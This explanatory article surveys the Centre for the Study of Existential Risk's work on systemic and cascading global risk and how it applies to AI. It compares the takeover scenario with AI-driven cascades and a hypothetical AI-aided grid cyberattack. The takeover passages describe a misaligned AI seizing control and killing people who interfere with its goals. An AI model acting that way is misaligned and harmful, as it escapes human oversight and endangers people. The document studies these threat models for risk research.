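# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk on systemic and cascading risk, and its application to AI

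## CSER and the study of catastrophe one hazard at a time

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge study events that could wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation, and look for ways to prevent them. Early researchers in this field mostly studied hazards such as asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and superintelligent machines one at a time. Since about 2018, some CSER researchers and colleagues elsewhere have developed a different account, in which a global catastrophe can result from many interacting failures and weaknesses without a single overwhelming event. This account implies that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without any AI system seizing control.

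### Founding and purpose

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees, and the software engineer and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), Price and Tallinn met in 2011, when they shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen. Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay more attention to the danger from AI. Price later talked to Rees, who was already known for his interest in threats to humanity's future, and the three agreed to set up the centre when Tallinn came to Cambridge to give a public lecture. Price dates the centre's start to the launch of its website in June 2012.

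The conversation that led to CSER was about AI, but under Rees's influence the centre soon took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). The first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015. CSER's *About us* page lists four research areas: biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. Since 2023 the centre has belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, whose *Our Research* page describes CSER's subject as risks that could lead to "human extinction or civilisational collapse". Most of the later work on interacting failures concerns collapse.

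### Listing hazards

*Existential Risks*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), shaped much of the early field. Bostrom listed eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth might end in a sudden disaster, in rough order of how probable he thought them. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, with tiny self-replicating robots eating the biosphere. Nuclear war came second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, just ahead of a genetically engineered virus. Natural disease, asteroid impact and runaway global warming were near the bottom. He gave most entries their own short causal explanation. An asteroid, for instance, would probably have to be more than a kilometre across to cause human extinction, and one at least that size hits the Earth about once every half a million years.

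A list of this kind lends itself to a simple calculation, which Bostrom called the direct way of estimating humanity's chances. The analyst assigns a probability to each specific disaster, adds the probabilities up and subtracts the total from one:

P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion.

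The formula works well enough if each disaster does its damage alone. It has no natural place for a pandemic and a war that humanity would survive separately but not together. An analyst could add "pandemic plus war" as an entry, but eleven entries already make 55 pairs, even without considering the order of events or the state of the world when each one strikes. Bostrom did leave some room for such cases. His list has a catch-all entry for the unforeseen, he noted that travel, the food trade and city life help a new disease to spread, and he allowed that a nuclear war might destroy civilisation while leaving survivors.

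CSER worked in a similar way in its first years. In early 2015 it opened a seminar series with a debate about experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, argued that an accidental release was unlikely but could start a pandemic that killed more than a billion people. From the probability and the death toll, he estimated that one laboratory doing this research for one year was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith of Cambridge, a co-author of the original H5N1 study, answered that the research was essential for deciding whether to spend millions on preparing for a pandemic that could easily arise naturally. In Hebden's report of the debate, the two men discussed one hazard and one way it could lead to deaths, and neither asked how food supplies or governments would hold up in a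 pandemic.

Studying one hazard at a time has advantages. It lets virologists concentrate on viruses, and for some hazards the state of society hardly matters. Stronger institutions would do little to protect people directly under a ten-kilometre asteroid, but astronomers who saw it early enough might help to divert it.

### Bostrom's definition and the search for a single killer

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition concerns only outcomes, so a long chain of small failures that ended in extinction would satisfy it as fully as an asteroid strike would. But the way researchers apply it encourages them to look for single hazards that could cause such an outcome on their own.

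To qualify as existential, a disaster must be global and humanity must be unable to recover from it. Bostrom contrasted such disasters with global but "endurable" ones, from which humanity could eventually recover. His examples of endurable disasters were moderate global warming, threats to biodiversity, major economic recessions and even a world war fought with conventional weapons. A researcher who asks whether each hazard alone could destroy humanity will therefore set most of them aside and keep a short list of very powerful ones. The discarded hazards may still matter in combination, for example if a long recession leaves governments too poor to handle a famine, but examining each one alone will not reveal this.

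There was also an ethical argument for this focus. Bostrom's later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), drew on a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys the whole of humanity's future. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to concentrate on whatever could kill the last 1%. Bostrom's framework also covered a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but he expected that civilisation would probably rebuild even after a complete collapse. He concluded that a plausible scenario of permanent collapse must include a reason why recovery would fail. He also observed that most discussion up to then had dealt with extinction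 alone. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from a think tank called the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), also found that writers more often used "existential risk" to mean extinction, and gave CSER's own website as an example.

Manheim offers a less philosophical explanation in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, suggesting that scenarios with one specific source receive more attention because people find them easier to understand and picture than a complex interplay of failures. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, a collection of work from CSER and its circle, trace the appeal back to flood myths, in which one disaster arrives from outside and a single forewarned man survives. They report that people often ask researchers what they should be most worried about, as if survival depended on guessing the right disaster. In their history of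 the field, systems thinking arrived only with a third wave of researchers from the late 2010s, many of whom did not share the outlook of Bostrom's generation. Yet CSER still describes the drivers of global catastrophic risk as "typically studied separately".

Global catastrophic risk is a broader idea than existential risk. It is the risk of catastrophic loss of life and well-being worldwide, with the death of 10% of humanity as a rough marker. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, prefer this concept because defining existential risk requires judging which outcomes are as bad as extinction. Their central criticism of the early literature is that its writers often treated risk and hazard as nearly the same thing.

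### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Most of the other terms needed to separate risk from hazard come from the study of ordinary disasters. A hazard is an event or process that threatens harm, such as an eruption, a pathogen or a failing AI system. A vulnerability is a weakness in a society or system that affects how badly a hazard damages it. Exposure is how, and how much, the hazard meets the vulnerability. Beard and Hobson illustrate all three with an earthquake, which seldom kills people by itself. People die because they live in and around buildings that can fall on them (the vulnerability) and because they have put those buildings where earthquakes happen (the exposure). Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas of the University of Copenhagen applied this division to existential risk in 2018. It is useful in practice because people can reduce a vulnerability even when they cannot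 prevent the hazard, for example by strengthening buildings against earthquakes.

Systemic risk is the potential for individual failures to spread until a whole system fails. A risk cascade is a chain in which one harmful impact triggers further linked ones. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which a cyclone knocks out the electricity supply and leaves people vulnerable to a deadly heat wave that follows. The most extreme outcome of such a chain is societal collapse, a rapid and lasting breakdown of political order and of the systems that keep most people alive.

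The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under the Act, a model can present a systemic risk even if nobody expects failures to spread from one system to another.

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 is the standard modern case of a failure that spread. American borrowers fell behind on their mortgages, and securities built from those mortgages lost value. Banks in many countries held these securities, often bought with borrowed money, and they became reluctant to lend to one another because none could be sure which of the others was about to fail. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, which "sent shockwaves through the financial world" (International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis [IIASA], 2017). Each bank's risk managers could estimate their own losses only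 by assuming that the rest of the system would behave more or less normally, and Lehman's failure made that assumption false for all of them at once. The mortgage defaults were the hazard, the banks' heavy borrowing was a vulnerability, and their holdings of the securities were their exposure.

Kemp and colleagues cite the crisis as an example of how global crises tend to occur, through failures that reinforce one another across countries and systems. It shows that a modest shock in one market can spread through financial links and do enormous damage within months. But governments rescued banks, shops still had food, and the crisis came nowhere near killing 10% of humanity. Anyone arguing that a cascade could kill that many people has to explain why it would not stop as this one did.

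### A hundred ladders

The links that spread the crisis are useful in normal times. They let a bank that runs short of cash borrow from another, and a country with a poor harvest import grain. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019), use a thought experiment to show how the same links can make small failures rarer and very large ones more likely.

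If 100 ladders stand independently and each has a 1 in 10 chance of falling, ten will fall on average, but the chance that all of them fall is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, because the others hold it up, but if the row does fall, all the ladders fall together.

Suppose the tied row has a 1% chance of falling as a whole in each trial, and that no ladder ever falls alone. The average number of fallen ladders drops from ten to one, so by that measure the rope makes them ten times safer. But the chance of losing all of them rises from practically nothing to 1%. Someone who watched fifty trials of the tied ladders would have about a 60% chance of seeing no fall, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the danger had gone.

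A distribution is "fat-tailed" when extreme events are rare but not astronomically so. Wealth is fat-tailed, with some people having more than a million times the average. Human height is thin-tailed, and no one on record has been more than twice as tall as the average person. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam argue that interdependence makes fat tails more likely and that standard statistical methods can then badly underestimate the chance of an extreme event. They add that after a crisis, people tend to block the particular chain of events that caused it but leave the underlying instability, so another crisis eventually follows in a different form.

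The ladder example also shows the weakness in adding up separate hazards. A table could give an accurate probability for each ladder and still leave out the rope. But the example has its conclusion built in, since a rope that pulls down everything or nothing is the extreme case. Real connections are partial, and people can cut them in an emergency, as regulators do when they halt trading. The thought experiment shows that connection can replace frequent small losses with rare total ones. Evidence about the world's food, power or financial systems is needed to establish how far this has happened in them.

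### Two pictures of AI catastrophe

The two ways of thinking lead to quite different accounts of AI risk. One is the takeover scenario, which was already in Bostrom's 2002 list. People build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and mistakenly give it the wrong goals. In one version, it is asked to solve a mathematical problem, so it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. In another, it takes over and carries out its faulty goals, and humanity gets only a small part of the future it might have wanted. Both versions assume that the machine's superior intelligence gives it the power to do these things. If that is right, the condition of society beforehand matters little, as with a very large asteroid impact, and nearly all the protection has to come from getting the goals right or not building the machine.

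In the cascade picture, AI is a source of shocks, and the damage depends heavily on the condition of the systems they hit. Arnscheidt and colleagues hold that AI could push the world towards catastrophe well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), by destabilising societies and economies and by interacting with biological and nuclear dangers. In a hypothetical case, banks, ports and electricity companies come to rely on the same AI supplier, and a fault or an attack disables its systems. Payments stop, freight piles up, and a government that many citizens already distrust handles the shortages badly. All of this could happen without the AI having any goals of its own. Spare capacity, food stocks and a working paper procedure would each limit the harm without any change to the AI.

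The takeover and cascade scenarios can overlap, since an AI system that sought control would probably find it easier to gain in a society already in crisis. But they require different evidence. A takeover depends on whether AI systems could acquire both harmful goals and the means to overpower everyone else, while a cascade depends on whether AI-driven shocks could spread far enough, and last long enough, to bring down the systems that keep people alive. Such a collapse would also have to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, and his demand for an explanation of why recovery would fail applies to AI as much as to nuclear war.

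## 2016 to 2018: two papers on how failures become global catastrophes

In 2018 the journal *Futures* published two papers on how failures grow into global catastrophes. Six authors, including CSER's co-founder Martin Rees, proposed sorting catastrophes by what breaks, how the damage spreads and why people fail to stop it. Liu, Lauta and Maas, based in Copenhagen, argued that slow, undramatic collapses may be a bigger problem than spectacular disasters. In their 2024 history of the field, Beard and Torres treat both papers as key sources for the field's turn to global systems thinking. Arnscheidt and colleagues built on both in their 2025 framework.

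### What breaks, how it spreads and why nobody stops it

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a catastrophe into three parts. In its example, an asteroid hits the Earth because nobody has the technology to deflect it (a failure of prevention). Dust spreads around the world (a global spread mechanism) and blocks sunlight long enough to ruin the food supply (a critical system).

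"Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks" defines a critical system as one whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. It arranges these systems in seven levels, from physical and biogeochemical systems such as the carbon cycle at the bottom, through cells, organs and whole organisms, to ecological and sociotechnological systems at the top. Higher systems depend on lower ones, but they also allow the Earth to support its present population. Losing electricity or water for a long time could therefore do more harm than the initial damage suggests, for example by causing unrest. The researchers hoped that specialists would eventually set a safe limit for each system. Without those limits, the classification can't be used to judge how much damage to a system would be too much.

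A regional crop failure does not become a global catastrophe unless something spreads the damage to most of humanity. Avin and colleagues sort the possible ways damage can spread into global natural systems, human networks and replicators. Winds and ocean currents carry dust and toxins, while airports and the internet carry people and information. Replicators, such as viruses, computer worms and some ideologies, make copies of themselves. These mechanisms are most powerful in combination. For example, a virus that kills fish would travel faster on an ocean current, and a human virus travels faster by plane.

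Avin and colleagues describe failures of prevention and mitigation at four levels: individual, interpersonal, institutional and beyond any single institution. Their main example is the Fukushima nuclear accident. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also promoted it, people moved between the industry and its regulator, and groupthink made these problems worse. They add that recovery and compensation, the conventional responses to disaster, are inadequate for threats that leave little time to react and no second chance.

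They then placed eight scenarios in a table of critical systems and spread mechanisms:

- asteroid impact
- volcanic super-eruption
- natural pandemic
- ecosystem collapse
- nuclear war
- bioengineered pathogen
- weaponised AI
- geoengineering termination shock (rapid warming after a programme to cool the planet stops)

They chose these scenarios for being familiar and plausible and for covering both natural and human causes, though they described AI accidents and weaponised AI as more speculative than a nuclear winter. The table is mainly useful for showing where different hazards do the same damage. An asteroid, an eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. A way of producing food without sunlight would help in all three cases, but someone who studied each hazard alone might think only of deflecting asteroids or dismantling warheads.

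A second table applies the same method to six strategies: asteroid deflection, digital resilience, food production without photosynthesis, limits on human contact during a pandemic, nuclear disarmament and restrictions on the spread of risky technologies. Digital resilience is included because many critical systems depend on computer networks, which an error or an attack could disrupt. Better protection would help in both cases, whether or not AI was involved.

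Avin and colleagues did not tabulate failures of prevention and mitigation, because doing so would split each scenario into many smaller ones. For example, a pandemic that starts because a government spent too little on monitoring animal disease requires different policies from one that starts with a laboratory escape. They also warn that a strategy does not deserve priority just because it is relevant to many scenarios, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each scenario matter too. Another weakness is that the tables do not show the order of events. They can show that a nuclear war would damage both food supply and health care, but not that hungry people would be more likely to fall ill.

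### An AI-aided cyberattack in three parts

A hypothetical attack shows how the classification works. A criminal group uses an AI system to find a flaw in control software that electricity companies in many countries use, and to write a worm that exploits it. The electricity supply is the first critical system to fail, and water pumps, refrigeration and hospitals soon follow. The worm is a replicator that spreads through a human network, the internet. Avin and colleagues describe the same combination, suggesting that a cyberattack could shut down health and security systems and disrupt mines and power plants. Prevention fails at several levels. An engineer puts off a software update, companies no longer train staff to run the grid by hand, and governments that distrust one another do not share a repair.

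AI might make such attacks more frequent by helping less skilled people carry them out, but it would not by itself make a blackout deadlier. A blackout would kill 10% of humanity only if the power stayed off across much of the world until food and clean water ran out. Avin and colleagues do not estimate how likely that is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists things that could contain the damage, including spare infrastructure, alternative suppliers and fallback procedures, and cautions that a failure will not necessarily spread between connected systems. The classification helps analysts look for these barriers, and it applies to accidents as well as attacks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends the same three parts for studying what would happen if people lost control of an advanced AI system.

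### The Easter Island example

Avin and colleagues thought that past collapses could help identify critical systems, and gave Easter Island (Rapa Nui) as an example. In their account, the islanders cut down too many palms to make canoes, which damaged the island's ecology and caused its food system to fail. Later evidence casts doubt on whether this collapse happened.

According to the popular "ecocide" theory, Rapa Nui's population reached about 15,000 and then crashed in the 1600s, before Europeans arrived in 1722. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues tested this in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), using the genomes of 15 islanders who probably lived before the 1860s. A population crash leaves traces in the genomes of the survivors' descendants, because they inherit their DNA from fewer ancestors. The researchers simulated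 many population histories and compared them with the real genomes. Histories in which only 10% to 50% of the population survived the 1600s did not fit. The best match was slow growth from the time the island was settled.

This method tracks relative changes in population, not absolute numbers, so a milder decline remains possible. It also cannot measure ecological damage, which Moreno-Mayar and colleagues do not dispute. Other evidence also counts against the simple story. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) fitted four models of the island's population to radiocarbon dates. There were too few dates to choose between the models, but none supported a collapse before European contact. Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island* (2025) reports that the islanders adapted to a drought that began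 around 1550 and lasted for centuries. The islanders may not have caused all of the tree loss either, since *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (2025) stresses the part that invasive rats played.

The island's documented collapse came later, and outsiders caused it. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population, a smallpox outbreak followed, and only about 110 people remained. This collapse also fits Avin and colleagues' classification, with ships as the human network and smallpox as the replicator. The classification does not depend on the palm story. But an analyst can fit a doubtful history into its three parts as easily as a true one, so a good fit is not evidence that a cascade happened.

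### Boring apocalypses

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) draws more heavily on historical collapses. The authors presented it in 2016 at CSER's first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, and it appeared in April 2018 in a special issue that collected many of the conference's papers. They call historical collapses "boring" because civilisations have often declined slowly, through many interacting problems. They cite Jared Diamond, whose book *Collapse* did much to popularise the ecocide theory of Easter Island, and the historian Niall Ferguson, who argues that a complex society can look stable for a long time and then fall after a slight disturbance. Slow decline and sudden collapse are compatible if weaknesses build up gradually until the society suddenly fails, but the authors do not test this against a set of cases.

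Liu and colleagues accept Bostrom's definition of an existential risk but object to the search for single events that could cause an existential catastrophe. They think an overwhelming hazard is sufficient for such a catastrophe but not necessary, because a minor shock might bring down a society that is already fragile. They also worry that success against well-known hazards could make people complacent. A government that has paid for vaccine factories or AI safety research may think it has dealt with the problem and avoid more difficult reforms.

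"Governing Boring Apocalypses" defines risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure, a formula from disaster studies, and sorts vulnerabilities and exposures into four categories: ontological, passive, active and intentional. Ontological ones come with being human or living on Earth. Passive vulnerabilities result from a failure to act, active ones from careless action, and intentional ones from a deliberate choice. These three correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. For exposures, "passive" means an indirect link to human activity and "active" means a direct one.

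| Category | Example of a vulnerability | Example of an exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | The human need for a steady supply of food, water and air | Living on a planet with supervolcanoes |
| Passive | No system for deflecting asteroids | AI and nuclear power, which people developed for other purposes |
| Active | Centralised electricity grids with similar designs | Farming and deforestation |
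| Intentional | Software flaws that intelligence services knowingly leave open | Nuclear weapons that countries keep as a deterrent |

The categories are useful because they suggest different remedies. No law can remove the human need for food, but a government can fund an asteroid defence or order its spies to report software flaws. Some intentional vulnerabilities are hard to remove because they have a purpose. For example, a country that keeps its nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack accepts some risk of accidental war to make its threat to retaliate more convincing. The authors admit that the line between passive and active vulnerabilities is thin. In the cyberattack example, a late software update could count as either.

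### Multiplying hazard, vulnerability and exposure

In a note, Liu and colleagues say that their formula expresses a relationship between variables and is "not a mathematically valid equation". An invented example shows why the warning matters. Suppose that a country of 100 million people has a 2% chance each year of a month-long blackout (the hazard). The blackout would cut off 25% of the population (the exposure), and 0.2% of those people would die (the vulnerability). The expected number of deaths per year is:

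100,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.002 = 1,000

Halving any of the three factors would halve the expected deaths, so a planner could choose whichever was cheapest to halve. Reducing any factor to zero would eliminate the risk.

Now suppose that the country joins its regional grids together, so that a blackout cuts off 50% of the population. If nothing else changes, the expected deaths double to 2,000. But the death rate was only 0.2% because three-quarters of the country still had electricity and could send generators and take in patients. With half the country in the dark, help runs short and the death rate rises to, say, 1%:

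100,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 10,000

The planner's estimate was too low by a factor of five. The multiplication is correct in both cases, but the planner changed the exposure and assumed that the vulnerability would stay the same. In a cascade the factors usually affect one another. The hazard could change as well, since an attacker has more reason to strike a grid whose failure would do more damage. As with the tied ladders, the average also doesn't show how rare and large the disaster is, since nobody would die in 49 years out of 50 and 500,000 people would die in the remaining year.

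### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, handle part of this problem by multiplying conditional probabilities. The authors, who were at Oxford, divide the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is then:

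p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Because g and e are conditional on the previous stage, an analyst can estimate each for the damaged world that stage would leave.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves their product, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise spending money on whichever is cheapest to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to one and very hard to reduce, so deflection and food security are better investments than an emergency response. For many other risks, each defence gets more expensive to improve as spending on it rises, so a large budget should be split among all three.

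The two schemes suit different purposes. Avin and colleagues list many specific systems (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count 45), which helps in deciding which experts to consult. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues focus on where people could intervene. They point out that natural and engineered pandemics might need different policies even if both damaged the same systems and spread in the same way. They also consider only extinction, a much higher threshold than global catastrophe. In their terms, the hypothetical cyberattack would have a malicious origin and spread by cascading, but it could not directly kill people who live far from any electricity grid. It could lead to extinction only if civilisation collapsed and never recovered, leaving the survivors unable to cope with some later disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the likelihood of such a permanent loss an open question.

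Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between different risks and between the three defences. They illustrate the problem with the deadliest accident in aviation history, at Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted many planes there, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two collided on the runway. An analyst who multiplied the chance of a terrorist attack by the usual chance of a runway collision would have greatly underestimated the chance of both happening, because the attack had removed the usual protection.

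### AI short of superintelligence

Liu and colleagues used AI to illustrate what researchers miss when they look for a single cause of catastrophe. At the time, most research on existential risk from AI concerned the takeover scenario. Researchers asked whether an AI could rapidly improve itself, when human-level AI would arrive and how to align a superintelligence's goals with human values. Liu and colleagues thought this work was necessary, but argued that while superintelligence would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, one could also happen without it.

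Taken literally, the claim is right that superintelligence is not necessary for a catastrophe, since a nuclear war could cause one without any AI. It is too strong in calling superintelligence sufficient, because a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe only if it had harmful goals and nobody could stop it. That much weaker AI systems could add substantially to the danger is the more interesting claim. Turchin and Denkenberger reached a similar view within weeks in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which argues that different kinds of AI catastrophe dominate at different stages of the technology's development.

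Liu and colleagues' main example is surveillance. AI that combines hacking, satellite and sensor data, and autonomous drones could help governments find someone engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian government identify and repress its opponents. One system might do both in turn. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* includes a scenario in which surveillance needed against dangerous individuals gradually expands into totalitarian control. Liu and colleagues do not estimate whether the protection would outweigh the danger.

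The same surveillance could unsettle nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country believing that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. Submarines provide much of that assurance because they are hard to find. If AI made them easy to track, a government in a crisis might use its weapons first for fear of losing them. This is the strongest of the examples, because the weapons already exist and few further steps are needed for the AI to lead to mass death. But a navy that learned its submarines could be tracked might respond with decoys or new patrol routes. Maas (2023) later set out a broader range of military dangers, including technical failures, operator errors and AI in intelligence or logistics that indirectly contributes to escalation.

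Liu and colleagues also consider harms that are not catastrophic by themselves, such as unemployment from automation, widespread automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda. These might make the public anxious and distrustful, which could lead governments to pass rushed and counterproductive laws or to cooperate less with one another. Humanity would then be less able to deal with climate change, synthetic biology and AI itself. This argument has many steps, and Liu and colleagues offer no evidence for how strong each one is. Shared danger can also encourage cooperation. After the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in 1962, they set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. The effect of increased AI-driven harm on cooperation probably depends on whether governments blame one another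 for it.

### Misaligned AI as an "intended" vulnerability

Liu and colleagues list misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, as an intended vulnerability, alongside nuclear launch policies and software flaws that spies leave open. This is hard to defend, because they define an intended vulnerability as one that people create or keep specifically as a vulnerability, and developers can build misaligned AI by mistake. Their list of exposures more accurately puts AI among arrangements "intended for something else". Misaligned AI also seems more like a hazard than a vulnerability.

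Liu and colleagues may have meant only that people build AI deliberately, because elsewhere they describe the creation of dangerous technologies as a matter of intent. But they class the weaknesses of electricity grids as negligence, even though people build grids deliberately too. By contrast, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class the risk of an AI unexpectedly learning to kill people who might interfere with its goals as "unseen", meaning that the few people who trigger it do not know of the potential harm. Once developers have heard the warnings, which Bostrom was already giving in 2002, their category of accident fits better. It covers harm that people foresee but do not intend, and its nearest equivalent in the Copenhagen classification is negligence.

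How misaligned AI is classed affects policy. If it is classed as intentional, the natural response is to find and deter people who want a catastrophe. If it is classed as negligence, governments should concentrate on the much larger number of developers who do not want one, and use safety standards, inspections and legal liability to make them more careful.

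## 2019 to 2025: worst-case climate research and a general framework

The two 2018 papers offered ways to classify failures, but no method for judging whether a chain of failures could end in catastrophe. Over the next few years, CSER researchers applied the same thinking to particular hazards. CSER's *Global systemic risk* lists volcanoes and climate change among the early subjects. The work on volcanoes identified "pinch points", where critical infrastructure is so close to volcanic activity that even a moderate eruption could cause damage worldwide.

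"Climate Endgame", published in August 2022, proposed a method for studying such chains. Only one of its eleven authors, Luke Kemp, who led the paper, worked at CSER. The others were at institutions such as Nanjing University, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the University of Exeter. In 2025 Arnscheidt and colleagues published a framework that covers any hazard. Nine of that paper's twelve authors were at CSER.

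### Why study the worst cases

Kemp and colleagues asked whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, and argued that researchers had barely studied the question. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, gave too little coverage to warming of 3°C or more relative to its likelihood. Kemp and colleagues attributed this partly to the Paris Agreement, which focused attention on 1.5°C and 2°C, and partly to a scientific culture that avoids sounding alarmist. Studying how a drought might lead to a financial crisis is also harder than studying the drought itself.

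Even if we knew all future emissions, we could not say how hot the world would get. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air causes 3°C of warming, but Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% chance that the figure is above 4.5°C. The effects on society are even less certain. The researchers call this "deep uncertainty", in which nobody knows the probabilities, the exact chain of causes or even the full range of outcomes. Analysts therefore cannot reliably calculate an average outcome.

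One alternative is the minimax criterion, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes. It can reverse a decision about whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Stopping the spraying suddenly would cause termination shock, the rapid warming in one of Avin and colleagues' eight scenarios. According to Kemp and colleagues, the typical result of spraying might be better than the warming it offset, but the worst result might be worse. Someone using minimax would then reject spraying, even though a comparison of typical results would favour it.

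The weakness of minimax is that the policy it recommends depends on which worst case the analyst accepts as plausible. An analyst who accepts extreme enough scenarios could rule out almost any policy. Kemp and colleagues admit that "plausible" is ambiguous and mention a less extreme rule, which ranks decisions by a weighted sum of their best and worst outcomes.

"Climate Endgame" also describes political uses for this research. Studies of nuclear winter in 1983 strengthened public support for disarmament. The paper suggests that governments could sign a "tail risk treaty", whose stronger commitments would take effect when warning signs of abrupt climate change appeared.

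### Four strands of research and the role of human responses

The agenda has four strands:

- the long-term state of the Earth under extreme warming
- the ways in which climate change could cause mass death and illness
- the fragility of societies, including risk cascades and human responses
- integrated catastrophe assessment, which combines all this evidence into one judgement of worst cases

The first strand includes irreversible changes. In one model of Antarctica, about 2°C of warming triggers the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and the ice does not return to its present state even if temperatures return to present levels.

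For the second, Kemp and colleagues expect the main killers to be famine and undernutrition, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases spread by animals such as mosquitoes. They cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9% of which had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or systemic risk. Some direct effects could be very large. In the four main maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C.

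The third strand concerns how societies respond to a shock, because a lost harvest does not kill people if they can buy food from elsewhere. Past collapses may offer clues, but Kemp and colleagues urge caution in drawing lessons from premodern societies, and the dispute over Easter Island supports this. Modern trade is more likely to spread a shock if a few dominant suppliers serve everyone else.

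Liu and colleagues defined risk by hazard, vulnerability and exposure. "Climate Endgame" adds human responses as a fourth determinant, following earlier research on complex climate risks. For example, a government that fears a food shortage may ban grain exports. Importing countries then face higher prices, and other exporters may copy the ban. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that such restrictions usually push prices up further. Responses can also stop a cascade, as the bank rescues of 2008 did. An analyst who ignores responses could therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger.

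### Thresholds of 10% and 25%

Kemp and colleagues define global catastrophic risk as the probability that, within years or decades, 25% of the world's population dies and critical systems such as food are severely disrupted. They use "global decimation risk" for the same disruption with a loss of 10% or more. In a world of eight billion people, 25% is 2 billion deaths and 10% is 800 million. They meant the 10% threshold to mark a loss that has a precedent and the 25% threshold to mark one that doesn't. They call the thresholds "partly arbitrary" and intend them as rules of thumb.

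Arbitrary thresholds do little harm to research on how a famine spreads. They matter more when people compare probabilities, because two analysts who agreed about everything else would give different probabilities of "global catastrophe" if one set the threshold at 10% and the other at 25%.

Readers can also mistake a threshold for a forecast. *Planetary Solvency*, a report from IFoA, the professional body for British actuaries, uses a severity scale with levels that include "catastrophic", "decimation" and "extreme". The scale separately rates 3°C of warming by 2050 and more than 4 billion deaths as "extreme", but IFoA stresses that this does not mean the warming would cause the deaths. The report does not plot a path for mortality because its researchers found too little research on mass death from interacting climate, natural and social risks.

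### Two billion people in extreme heat

The most concrete result in "Climate Endgame" is an estimate of how many people would live in extreme heat around 2070. Kemp and colleagues used nine climate models to find where the average annual temperature would exceed 29°C, and combined this with a projection of where people would live. Only 0.8% of the Earth's land is that hot now. Under SSP3-7.0, a scenario they describe as medium-high for emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places that hot, compared with 30 million now.

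A second set of maps compares the hot areas with the 2021 Fragile States Index, a measure of political instability. The hot areas overlap strikingly with countries that are already fragile. The maps also mark the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

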